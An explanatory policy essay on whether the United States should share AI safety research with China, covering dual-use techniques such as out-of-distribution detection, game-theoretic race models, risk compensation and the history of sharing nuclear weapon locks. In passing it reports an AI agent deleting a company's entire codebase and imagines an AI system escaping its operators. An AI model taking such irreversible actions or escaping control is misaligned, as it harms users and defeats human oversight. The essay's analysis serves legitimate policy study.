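# Choosing which AI safety research to share with China without strengthening its military

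## What does sharing AI safety research with China involve?

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse or by escaping human control. The United States and China lead in AI, and researchers and officials disagree about how much of this research the two countries should share. Sharing could make accidents less likely in both countries. It could also help the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, because many methods that make an AI system safer also make it work better. Most of the literature is written from the perspective of the United States and its allies, though Chinese institutions have their own views and suspicions.

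Suppose a laboratory finds a better method of out-of-distribution detection, which means detecting input unlike anything in a model's training data. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes one such method, gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a cooking recipe. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), even very large models can be confidently wrong about material far from what they learned. A detector flags such material for further checking.

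The civilian use is to help AI agents avoid accidents. Agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. According to another survey, *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), they should know when a request or situation is beyond their capability. In July 2025 an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of irreversible harm that users did not anticipate. An agent that stopped and asked whenever it met something unfamiliar might avoid some such accidents.

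Armies have the same problem with target recognition, the software that identifies vehicles and other objects in images from cameras or radar. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) describes recognisers built on the assumption that every object they encounter will belong to a class they were trained on. A recogniser trained only on tanks and trucks must therefore label a tractor as one or the other. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army's research laboratory, added a component that handles unknown classes and tested the result on both a defence dataset and CIFAR-10, a standard civilian collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Chinese military researchers want the same capability. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), from China's National University of Defense Technology, calls the accurate and robust recognition of any target "in an open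 world" an unresolved problem for radar images. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found requests for sensor enhancement and data fusion among the thousands of calls for AI proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

A method designed for chatbots will not work in a drone without adaptation, but the ideas behind it can transfer. Many existing detectors assume a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. Language models are not built that way, which is why *AP-OOD* was developed. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies techniques from computer vision to language models by treating each choice of the next word as a classification. The resulting detectors catch false statements in reasoning tasks and need no extra training. How much an army would gain from a given paper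 on the subject depends on how hard the adaptation is, which cannot be judged from the paper's title.

### The branches of safety research

The Singapore Consensus is a useful overview of AI safety research for this purpose because Chinese and Western experts produced it together. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from Alibaba, Huawei, Tsinghua University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers only technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

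Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Scientists still cannot say what goals, if any, a current model has, so in practice alignment research concentrates on behaviour, according to Bengio and colleagues. Robustness is reliability under unfamiliar conditions or when an opponent tries to make the system fail. The detector described above falls under robustness. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. For instance, a researcher might look for the internal pattern that accompanies deception.

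An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions, while others take the form of red teaming, in which people deliberately hunt for weaknesses and openings for misuse. Misuse safeguards stop a model from helping users do harm, for example through trained refusals or filters on what it may output. They leak: one competition in 2025 produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Verification mechanisms, finally, are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power trained it. (Software engineers also use "verification" for showing that a program meets its specification, which overlaps with this sense but is narrower.)

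Agreement on this list does not imply agreement about weapons, because the experts who have found the most common ground on safety research have mostly done so by setting the military question aside. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose contributors are mostly Chinese, calls for coordinated evaluation and verification across countries. It describes military AI as an important part of safety governance but expressly leaves it out. Bengio and colleagues leave out narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and that rule also excludes a drone's target-recognition system.

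### Controllability, reliability and dual use

Controllability is how far the people responsible for an AI system can direct, correct and stop it. Reliability is how consistently the system does its task in the conditions where people use it. A system can have one without the other. A drone that obeys every recall order but mistakes buses for missile launchers is controllable but unreliable. Another drone might find the right target nearly every time but be impossible to recall after launch, which makes it reliable but barely controllable. Someone who fears a rival's drones would usually want the rival to be able to recall them, but would not want their aim to improve.

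Control and reliability are hard to separate because the same work often improves both. A detector that flags unfamiliar objects improves control by letting a human operator decide what to do about them, and it improves reliability by leaving the machine only the cases it is likely to get right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, has a similar double effect. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this method as its example of a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that the system performs better as a side effect of becoming safer.

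This kind of research is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Electricity and spreadsheets are dual use too, so calling research dual use does little to settle what to share. The decision depends on weighing the military gain, which is how much a shared result improves a military's performance, against how much the same result helps prevent harm.

### From published papers to shared laboratories

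Researchers can share work with or without direct contact. Open publication requires none, since anyone, including people in China, can read a posted paper. Releasing code shares more than a paper does, because the recipient gets a working tool and need not rebuild it from a description. Safaei and colleagues put the source code of their target recogniser online, although one of the two institutions behind it belongs to the US Army. The British government's AI safety institute also openly released Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. Chinese researchers publish too, and their monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety grew by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review that drew on the research group Concordia AI.

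Setting standards requires some contact, because several parties have to agree on a text. AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments released by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under a Chinese ministry. In expert talks, people meet in person. Many of these talks are Track II dialogues, in which the experts do not officially represent their governments. At one in Venice, Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a subject the two sides could work on. Participants in such meetings can ask questions, and an unguarded answer may reveal more than the speaker's published work.

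Joint testing requires access to the model as well as discussion. In 2024, OpenAI let the American and British AI safety institutes test its o1 model together before release. The two countries are close allies.

The closest form of sharing is engineers working side by side, which passes on tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody can fully write down. Bucknall and colleagues credit American ventures like Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998, with a significant boost to China's technology industry. Other countries benefited too, because in 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced deep learning worldwide.

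These forms of sharing carry different risks and can't be ranked simply from safe to dangerous. A joint project passes on the most know-how, but only to a few people whom the host can vet beforehand. A paper conveys less, but anyone can read it, and nobody can recall it once it is published. Joint projects also carry risks that publication doesn't. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner may learn sensitive details of the other side's infrastructure, or plant a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that the two build together.

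The same paper distinguishes coordination from collaboration, which diplomats tend to conflate, and uses "cooperation" to cover both. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals, but each works independently and in parallel. In collaboration, they pursue shared goals jointly. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed how they intended to guide AI, was coordination, and the Anglo-American testing was collaboration. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reported that Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026. By these definitions, both look closer to coordination, since neither government promised joint technical work. Much sharing fits neither definition well. The author of an open paper needs no agreement with a reader in China, and in the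 early 1960s the United States simply gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from being used without a code.

### Who decides, and who receives

Governments, laboratories, universities and individual researchers all make these choices. Governments write export controls, screen investments and decide with whom their own institutes will test models, though Bucknall and colleagues describe how states weigh the risks of dealing with a rival as opaque. Laboratories decide what to publish, what to keep as a trade secret and whether to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Universities typically ask staff to consider how others might misuse their research and to look into a foreign partner's military links. Often the first decision, and the only one that matters, is a single researcher's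 decision to put a paper online. Most existing procedures don't address specific technologies, so they give that researcher little help in telling a harmless evaluation from one with military value.

The Chinese policy that most worries American officials is military-civil fusion, an effort to bring the country's civilian and defence sectors together so that the PLA can draw on civilian technology. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, building on reforms that go back to Deng Xiaoping, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defence policy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, note that Beijing now uses the term less often in public, but its goals for the defence sector haven't changed. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two,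 close to three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and some were universities without well-documented defence ties. However, state-owned companies and defence-affiliated institutes held eleven of the top fifteen places, and the notices exclude classified contracts. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, considered the concern legitimate but the policy widely misunderstood. It cited the Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, which the administration had called a participant in military-civil fusion on scant evidence. The contract data support both points, since research shared with a civilian organisation in China may reach the PLA but will not necessarily do so.

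### Two ways to get it wrong

A decision-maker can withhold a result that would have prevented a shared disaster. Bengio and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety because an accident anywhere can damage trust in the whole industry. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that instability in one country, whether from AI-enabled cyber operations or from biological research, can quickly spread to other countries.

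The opposite error is to share a result that strengthens an opponent's military. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) sees value in keeping a competitor's AI safe, but warns that collaboration even on safety could give China capabilities it might one day use against the United States and its allies. It recommends favouring subjects such as risk-management procedures and incident reporting over technical ones. This reduces the chance of helping the PLA, but a good procedure for reporting accidents can't replace a detector that might prevent them.

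Withholding research also gains only time, since China's researchers would probably make most of the same discoveries themselves. On this view, sharing gives up lead time, which is how many months sooner the recipient gets a result than it would have without help. RAND replies that even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

Sharing safety research also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to SCSP. Officials who see calls for caution that way may suspect that a safety method from the same laboratories is meant to slow China's progress, and decide not to use it. The PLA's engineers would not have that reason to ignore the same paper if they were reading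 it for its effect on a target recogniser.

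## Does making a rival's AI safer reduce danger or increase it?

Helping China make its AI safer would lower the chance that any one Chinese system causes an accident. But it might also lead Chinese users, including the PLA, to run more systems and trust them with more dangerous work, so the total danger could rise or fall.

One argument for helping is that some accidents cross borders. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes an AI adviser that analyses intelligence, wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first. If China's leaders followed such advice, the resulting war would harm Americans as well as Chinese. Criminals could also steal and use a Chinese cyberweapon, as they have already done with cyberweapons that the US government developed. A loss of control could spread further still, since an AI system that escaped its operators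 in Shanghai could reach computers anywhere.

Competition makes such accidents more likely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) is faster and easier for those who disregard safety, so the most reckless developer may build it first. A safety method that took little time and barely reduced performance would weaken the temptation to disregard safety, but Chinese developers would be affected only if they had the method.

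The case against helping is that a government that distrusts its AI will use it more cautiously. Stafford and his co-authors attribute the major powers' reluctance to field fully autonomous weapons to fear of horrific mistakes, such as killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. A partial advance in safety might persuade a government that the remaining risk is acceptable, even if it is still large. The government might also change what the system does, for example from sorting satellite images for an analyst to choosing targets.

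### Risk compensation and car safety

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of American car safety rules. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the mid to late 1960s the federal government required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman reasoned that these features made accidents less harmful to the driver, and that some drivers would therefore drive less carefully.

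*Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) reported evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the conclusion Peltzman was most confident in, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman argued that the rules protected people inside cars, but that extra deaths among people outside them, such as pedestrians, cancelled the gain.

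Later studies have mostly found that the rules saved lives. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found that seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used detailed records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, whereas Peltzman had relied on broad trends. Cars built to the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile travelled. They were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, although Peltzman's theory predicts more of these collisions. The study estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives.

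Researchers argued for decades about whether car safety standards saved lives. In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (1984), Graham and Garber observed that many researchers still believed the standards had failed. In *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993), Keeler treated the matter as unsettled despite extensive research. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt laws across the United States and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign of more careless driving. Drivers may therefore offset part of a safety improvement, but the evidence that they offset all of it is weak.

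That is mildly reassuring about AI, but the 1981 study measured occupant deaths per mile, which leaves out any change in how far people drive. Drivers don't usually travel three times as far because they have seat belts, but an army might well buy three times as many drones if they became more dependable. The car studies are therefore weak evidence about growth in the number of systems, which is the response that matters most here.

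### How far deployment can grow before accidents rise

Making a military's AI systems safer can lead to more accidents if the military responds by running many more of them. Suppose that it runs ten systems, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. It can expect 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 accidents a year, or one every five years. If a shared safety method then halves each system's risk to 1%, the military can expect fewer accidents than before only if it runs fewer than 20 systems. It can expect 0.15 accidents a year with 15 systems and 0.25 with 25.

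Suppose a military runs N systems, each with accident probability p, so that expected accidents are Np. A safety method cuts each system's probability by a fraction r, to (1 − r)p, and the military then runs N′ systems. Expected accidents fall only if N′(1 − r)p is less than Np, so the growth in deployment, N′/N, must be less than 1/(1 − r).

For a 50% cut, that factor is 2, so the break-even point in the example is 20 systems. Small cuts are much easier to cancel than large ones, since growth of about 11% offsets a 10% cut, while offsetting a 90% cut takes a tenfold increase.

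The rule treats all accidents as equally harmful. If the military also moves its systems into riskier roles, the calculation has to include the increase in harm per accident. For example, if the 15 safer systems do work in which an accident is three times as harmful, expected harm is 15 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.45, where 1 is the harm from one of the original accidents. That is more than double the starting figure of 0.2.

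Military strength grows with deployment whether accidents rise or fall. If the military deploys 15 systems instead of 10, the world has a quarter fewer accidents, but the military has 50% more systems, and each may also perform better. A government could therefore refuse to share the method even if it judged that the method prevents accidents.

How much a safety improvement increases deployment depends on what was holding deployment back. If commanders kept a drone out of service because it often missed its target, a method that improved its aim would encourage them to use it. A method that only made it obey recall orders more reliably might change their plans very little, because unreliable recall wasn't why they had held it back. Accidents can become less likely without much extra deployment when they worry outsiders more than they worry the owner.

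### What models of technology races imply

Game theorists have studied the same problem by modelling AI development as a race. Their models are too simplified to predict what China would do, but they show how a safety improvement can change a competitor's choices.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

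When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With enmity e, a win is worth se more to the team than a rival's win. But the cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because it already had a one-in-n chance of winning and would now win with a more dangerous system. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both choose complete safety.

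The version of the model in which every team can see every team's capability is more relevant to sharing. In it, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5. If the leader shares a method that also improves performance and so halves its lead, its safety level drops to 0.25. Armstrong and his co-authors nevertheless list sharing technologies as a way to build trust, which lowers enmity. In this example, enmity would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.4 to make up for the smaller lead. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team by the same amount, so it leaves out the most hopeful possibility, a discovery that lets teams reach the same safety with less delay.

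Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted this model to two states pursuing a dangerous military technology. In their version, a higher score makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee victory. They call a race decisive when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety.

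Information about a rival's capability can slow a race or make it more dangerous. A state that learns it is hopelessly behind may stop competing, while two states that learn they are close may both abandon precautions. Ignorance can also be dangerous, as in the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sharing the results of AI evaluations could prevent that kind of mistake, because they show what a country's models can do. In a close and decisive race, however, the same results could make both sides less careful.

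In the basic model, only the winner can cause the disaster. Another finding is that when the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state receives less of the benefit of its own precautions, and both usually take fewer. This version fits AI better, because American and Chinese laboratories all run powerful systems long before anyone could be said to have won. It also strengthens the case for giving a rival safety methods that take little time or money to use, since these are less tempting to skip.

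*Safety Not Guaranteed* addresses safety improvements most directly. In its model, two states' knowledge of a technology advances by chance over time through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The technology is perfectly safe at the third level, so a state that waits until then can avoid the danger if its rival doesn't win first. Stafford and colleagues assume that a shared disaster is worse for each state than losing the race.

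In the model, making the most powerful version safer can raise the overall chance of disaster, because states start taking a risk that they used to avoid. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states hold back from using that version if each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but they use it at every stage of the race if the chance is below about 17%. An improvement from 21% to 16% therefore makes disaster more likely overall. Once both states are using it anyway, further improvements do reduce the danger. These figures describe the least dangerous outcome possible in the model, so real states could do worse.

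Safety improvements are more likely to reduce danger when rivals are more hostile, because bitter rivals are already willing to deploy dangerous technology and have less caution to lose. Friendlier rivals are more cautious, so a safety advance has to be larger before it does more good than harm. The authors suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial advance until they can reduce the risk substantially. They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version of the technology, so that states choose it over the dangerous one.

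In the model, when enmity is high, a state that is behind but still able to win may gamble on technology it doesn't understand, and the danger falls if it catches up. The few experiments on the question have similar results. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Export controls that keep China behind could therefore make its developers less careful, although they might give up if the gap were wide enough. Stafford and his co-authors warn against using the model's result as a general argument for closing gaps, and consider reducing enmity a better aim.

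Sharing can also be part of a bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a leader that shares some discoveries on condition that the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work. Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries civilian nuclear technology in return for not building nuclear weapons. Cash payments tend to fail in the model because the leader will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to compete. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. Where the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The leader must also have something it can withhold, and a laboratory that publishes its safety methods openly can no longer withhold them.

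### Safer progress and safer recklessness

Newer models separate kinds of safety improvement that older ones tend to merge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves, slowing down so that safety keeps up. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

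Low risk leads to racing and high risk leads to pacing, and either can happen in between. This fits the idea of risk compensation. But faster progress in safety favours pacing, because a company that stays at the threshold can then develop almost as fast as one that races, so it gains little by racing.

This example applies the paper's formulas to the profit figures in its illustrations and assumes a constant disaster rate of 0.3 above the threshold. If safety advances at half of the maximum development speed, the companies pace only when the disaster rate is at least 0.5, so they race. If safety advances at 90% of the maximum speed, racing stops being an equilibrium once the disaster rate exceeds 0.2, so they pace. If safety still advances at 90% but the disaster rate falls to 0.05, the companies race again, because pacing requires a rate of at least 0.1.

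Research that lets developers build more powerful systems safely should therefore encourage restraint, while research that only makes reckless development less deadly could discourage it. The model can't be used to decide whether to share, because it assumes that both companies face the same safety threshold from the start and that neither can keep its safety knowledge to itself. Its results suggest that a method's purpose matters more than whether it is called safety research.

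Restraint also depends on seeing what a rival is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that pacing is harder to sustain when a company's new capabilities take longer to become visible, because the company can build a larger lead in secret. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers companies that can stop permanently but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If a company has little trust in its rival's rationality, both race until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire by tempting each company to wait for the other to stop first. These results give verification mechanisms a value that other safety research lacks, because a rival that can check a promise to slow down has less reason to race.

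Other recent work gives less reason to expect restraint. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a more fragmented industry puts more of the total into speed. More resources per company always bring powerful AI sooner, and whether they also make that AI more dangerous depends on the number of competitors. Free safety research could work like extra resources if a laboratory moved engineers it no longer needed for safety work into faster development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the United States and China as equal players, finds that even a high shared risk does not deter racing. If that is correct, withholding safety research would do little to encourage caution.

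### When the AI is inside a weapon

Weapons are the hardest case because making a weapon more reliable might prevent a conflict that nobody wanted, but it would also make the weapon more dangerous to the soldiers facing it and could help its owner win a war.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, warned in his 2016 report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that an autonomous weapon may repeat a mistake until it runs out of ammunition, whereas a person with a gun may notice and stop. Other weapons with the same software may make the same mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, although crews were supposed to supervise the system. A Chinese system that made the same error over the Taiwan Strait might kill an American crew in peacetime, and Washington would have little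 time to work out whether the attack was deliberate.

Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that rival militaries share an interest in avoiding such accidents. Their proposals included public statements about the importance of testing and more openness about how each military tests its AI. Neither requires a country to hand over its best methods. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that militaries pursuing technological superiority may lose control of what they build. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, whom Stafford and his co-authors cite, expect the riskiest period to come just after AI makes a new military capability possible, when errors are most likely. If they are right, advice on testing would be most useful then, before a flawed system spreads through the force.

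The objection to making a rival's AI safer is that it would help an enemy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the belief that military superiority brings security, which it traces to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He argued that a clear imbalance of power prevents war, since the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. On this view, better testing in China would narrow an American advantage that keeps the peace. A Chinese leader who doubted that his drones could find American ships would have one more reason not to attack Taiwan. If war came anyway, every fault that American advice had removed would lead to more American or allied deaths. Some experts similarly feared that giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons would let it keep them at higher readiness.

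However, faults deter a leader only if he knows about them. A military that tests badly may believe its unreliable weapons work, and so be less cautious with them. Better testing would reveal the faults and might delay deployment. This is an advantage of sharing evaluation methods rather than improvements to the weapons, but it may not last, because engineers who know what is wrong can start to fix it.

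The two sides of this argument are also partly worried about different times. In peacetime, a Chinese drone that misidentifies an aircraft endangers both countries. In a war, the same fault mostly harms China, though the drone could still hit civilians or escalate the fighting. Both sides might therefore accept helping China with a recall system, which is useful mainly in peacetime, more readily than helping it with target recognition.

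### Deployment, spread and what the rival would do anyway

Much of the disagreement is over facts about the rival, most importantly how strongly its deployment of AI depends on safety. Making the PLA's software safer won't double the number of its drones if it lacks the chips, money or aircraft to build them, but it might if distrust of the software is the main obstacle. Evidence of the PLA's caution about AI therefore matters a good deal. The car studies can't replace that evidence, and the response in the race models is assumed rather than measured.

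How far the harm from an accident would spread also matters. More than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military moved rapidly to new aircraft. Those crashes did not endanger Germany or Japan, which had no reason to help prevent them. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss biological research, where the harm can spread much further. Anthrax that escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, but the influenza epidemic of 1977–1978, which probably also came from a laboratory, spread across the world. A Chinese drone that crashes on a test range would mostly harm China, whereas an AI system that spreads beyond its operators' control, or gives false warning of an attack, could harm other countries too.

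Preventing deaths from AI accidents in China has value even if it brings the United States no benefit, and accidents that never cross the border can still harm Chinese civilians and soldiers. A purely selfish country would take a narrower view, sharing only methods for preventing accidents that spread across borders and leaving the rest to China.

Finally, the rival may intend to deploy the system whether or not anyone shares safety research. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations suggested that this was very unlikely, but some of his colleagues remained worried until the first test in 1945. They still went ahead with the test, in a project driven largely by fear of a German bomb. A way to make the test safer would hardly have made the government more willing to run it. If China is similarly determined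 to field an AI system, safety research can make accidents rarer without causing much extra deployment.

Such determination is most likely when rivalry is intense, which is also when a stronger Chinese military would worry the United States most. Safety research is therefore most likely to prevent accidents when sharing it poses the greatest military risk.

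## What happened when nuclear safety technology was shared?

Between the 1960s and the 2000s, American officials repeatedly faced a similar choice about whether to help another country prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions. They shared safety technology with the Soviet Union and later with Russia, but withheld the most important devices from China and Pakistan. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares the four cases and argues that a government can share a simple idea even with an enemy, but that sharing complex devices requires trust between the two countries' scientists.

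### How the locks work

The first permissive action links (PALs) protected American bombs at allied bases. At one German airfield, American inspectors found an aircraft ready for take-off with nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry told the inspectors he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

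A permissive action link (PAL) puts the safeguard inside the weapon. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) explains that the system needs two codes entered close together, so nobody can arm a weapon alone. Guards and procedures are still necessary, and the U.S. Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes PALs as "supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons.

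Locks that prevent unauthorized use do little to prevent accidents. In 1961, a B-52 carrying two large nuclear bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the impact triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one bomb. Designers later enclosed the detonation system in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through "strong links", switches that stay open unless the arming system closes them. Inside the barrier are "weak links", parts that fail at a lower temperature or stress than the barrier does, so a fire disables the weapon before it can cause a detonation. American designers wanted each strong link to fail in fewer than one in a thousand accidents. With two independent links, the chance of both failing in an accident would be below one in a million.

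Environmental sensing devices block detonation unless they detect the conditions a weapon normally goes through on its way to a target, in the right order. For a missile warhead, these are strong acceleration, free fall and then deceleration. A thief who took the warhead without the missile therefore could not easily detonate it.

The locks changed a great deal. A Category A PAL, the earliest coded type, was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code. Crews plugged a portable controller into the weapon to unlock it. Engineers realised that someone with time and skill could wire around the switch. A Category F PAL has a 12-digit code, accepts several different codes and locks up after a few wrong attempts. It sits deep inside the weapon, behind protection that makes the weapon unusable if anyone tries to bypass the lock.

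An engineer can explain a Category A switch without describing the bomb it controls. But engineers building a Category F lock into a warhead must know where the arming circuits run and how to disable the warhead without causing an explosion. American specialists who gave detailed help with such a lock would learn about the other country's warhead and might reveal something about American ones.

### Handing an idea to the Soviet Union

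In the early 1960s the United States was still installing its first PALs, and its officials worried that a rogue Soviet officer might start a war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American scientists also discussed them with Soviet colleagues at a 1963 meeting of Pugwash, an international network of scientists who work informally to reduce the risk of war. Neither step required a treaty or a visit to a weapons laboratory, and the idea of a coded switch revealed little about American warheads.

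Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union used the idea. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union never had permissive action links (PALs) and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". The Soviet general Anatoli Gribkov implied that his country did have technical controls at some point. The episode is good evidence that rivals can share a simple safety idea. Because it is unclear whether the Soviet Union used the idea, there is only weak evidence that sharing it made anyone safer.

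American forces were themselves slow to adopt the locks, known as permissive action links (PALs). The military resisted PALs until it saw that they would let commanders disperse weapons more widely in a crisis without losing control of them. In 1981, almost 20 years after the first PALs, about half of American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

### Working beside Russian scientists

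The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left its weapons laboratories short of money and raised fears that warheads or nuclear material would go missing. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which began in 1994, brought American and Russian weapons scientists together to work on the problem. Ding treats it as the successful case of sharing complex technology. A steering committee oversaw the work, and a practice called "negative guidance" was meant to let scientists help each other without disclosing weapon designs.

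The United States and the Soviet Union had comparable experience of nuclear testing. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start its work with both Russia and China, describes the Russian collaboration as one between peers. China had conducted only about 45 tests, so an accidental disclosure by an American scientist would probably have taught a Chinese counterpart more than a Russian one.

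### China's requests

China asked for PALs in the early 1980s. Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, became the first Western visitor to the Lop Nur nuclear test site, and his hosts asked him to take the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

Contact between the laboratories continued through the 1980s. Chinese interest in weapons safety came up again in 1994, when Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main weapons laboratory. He and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making sure the weapons worked, and that safety depended mainly on careful handling. Chinese warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design property that prevents an accidental detonation at any single point in the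 explosives from causing a significant nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident.

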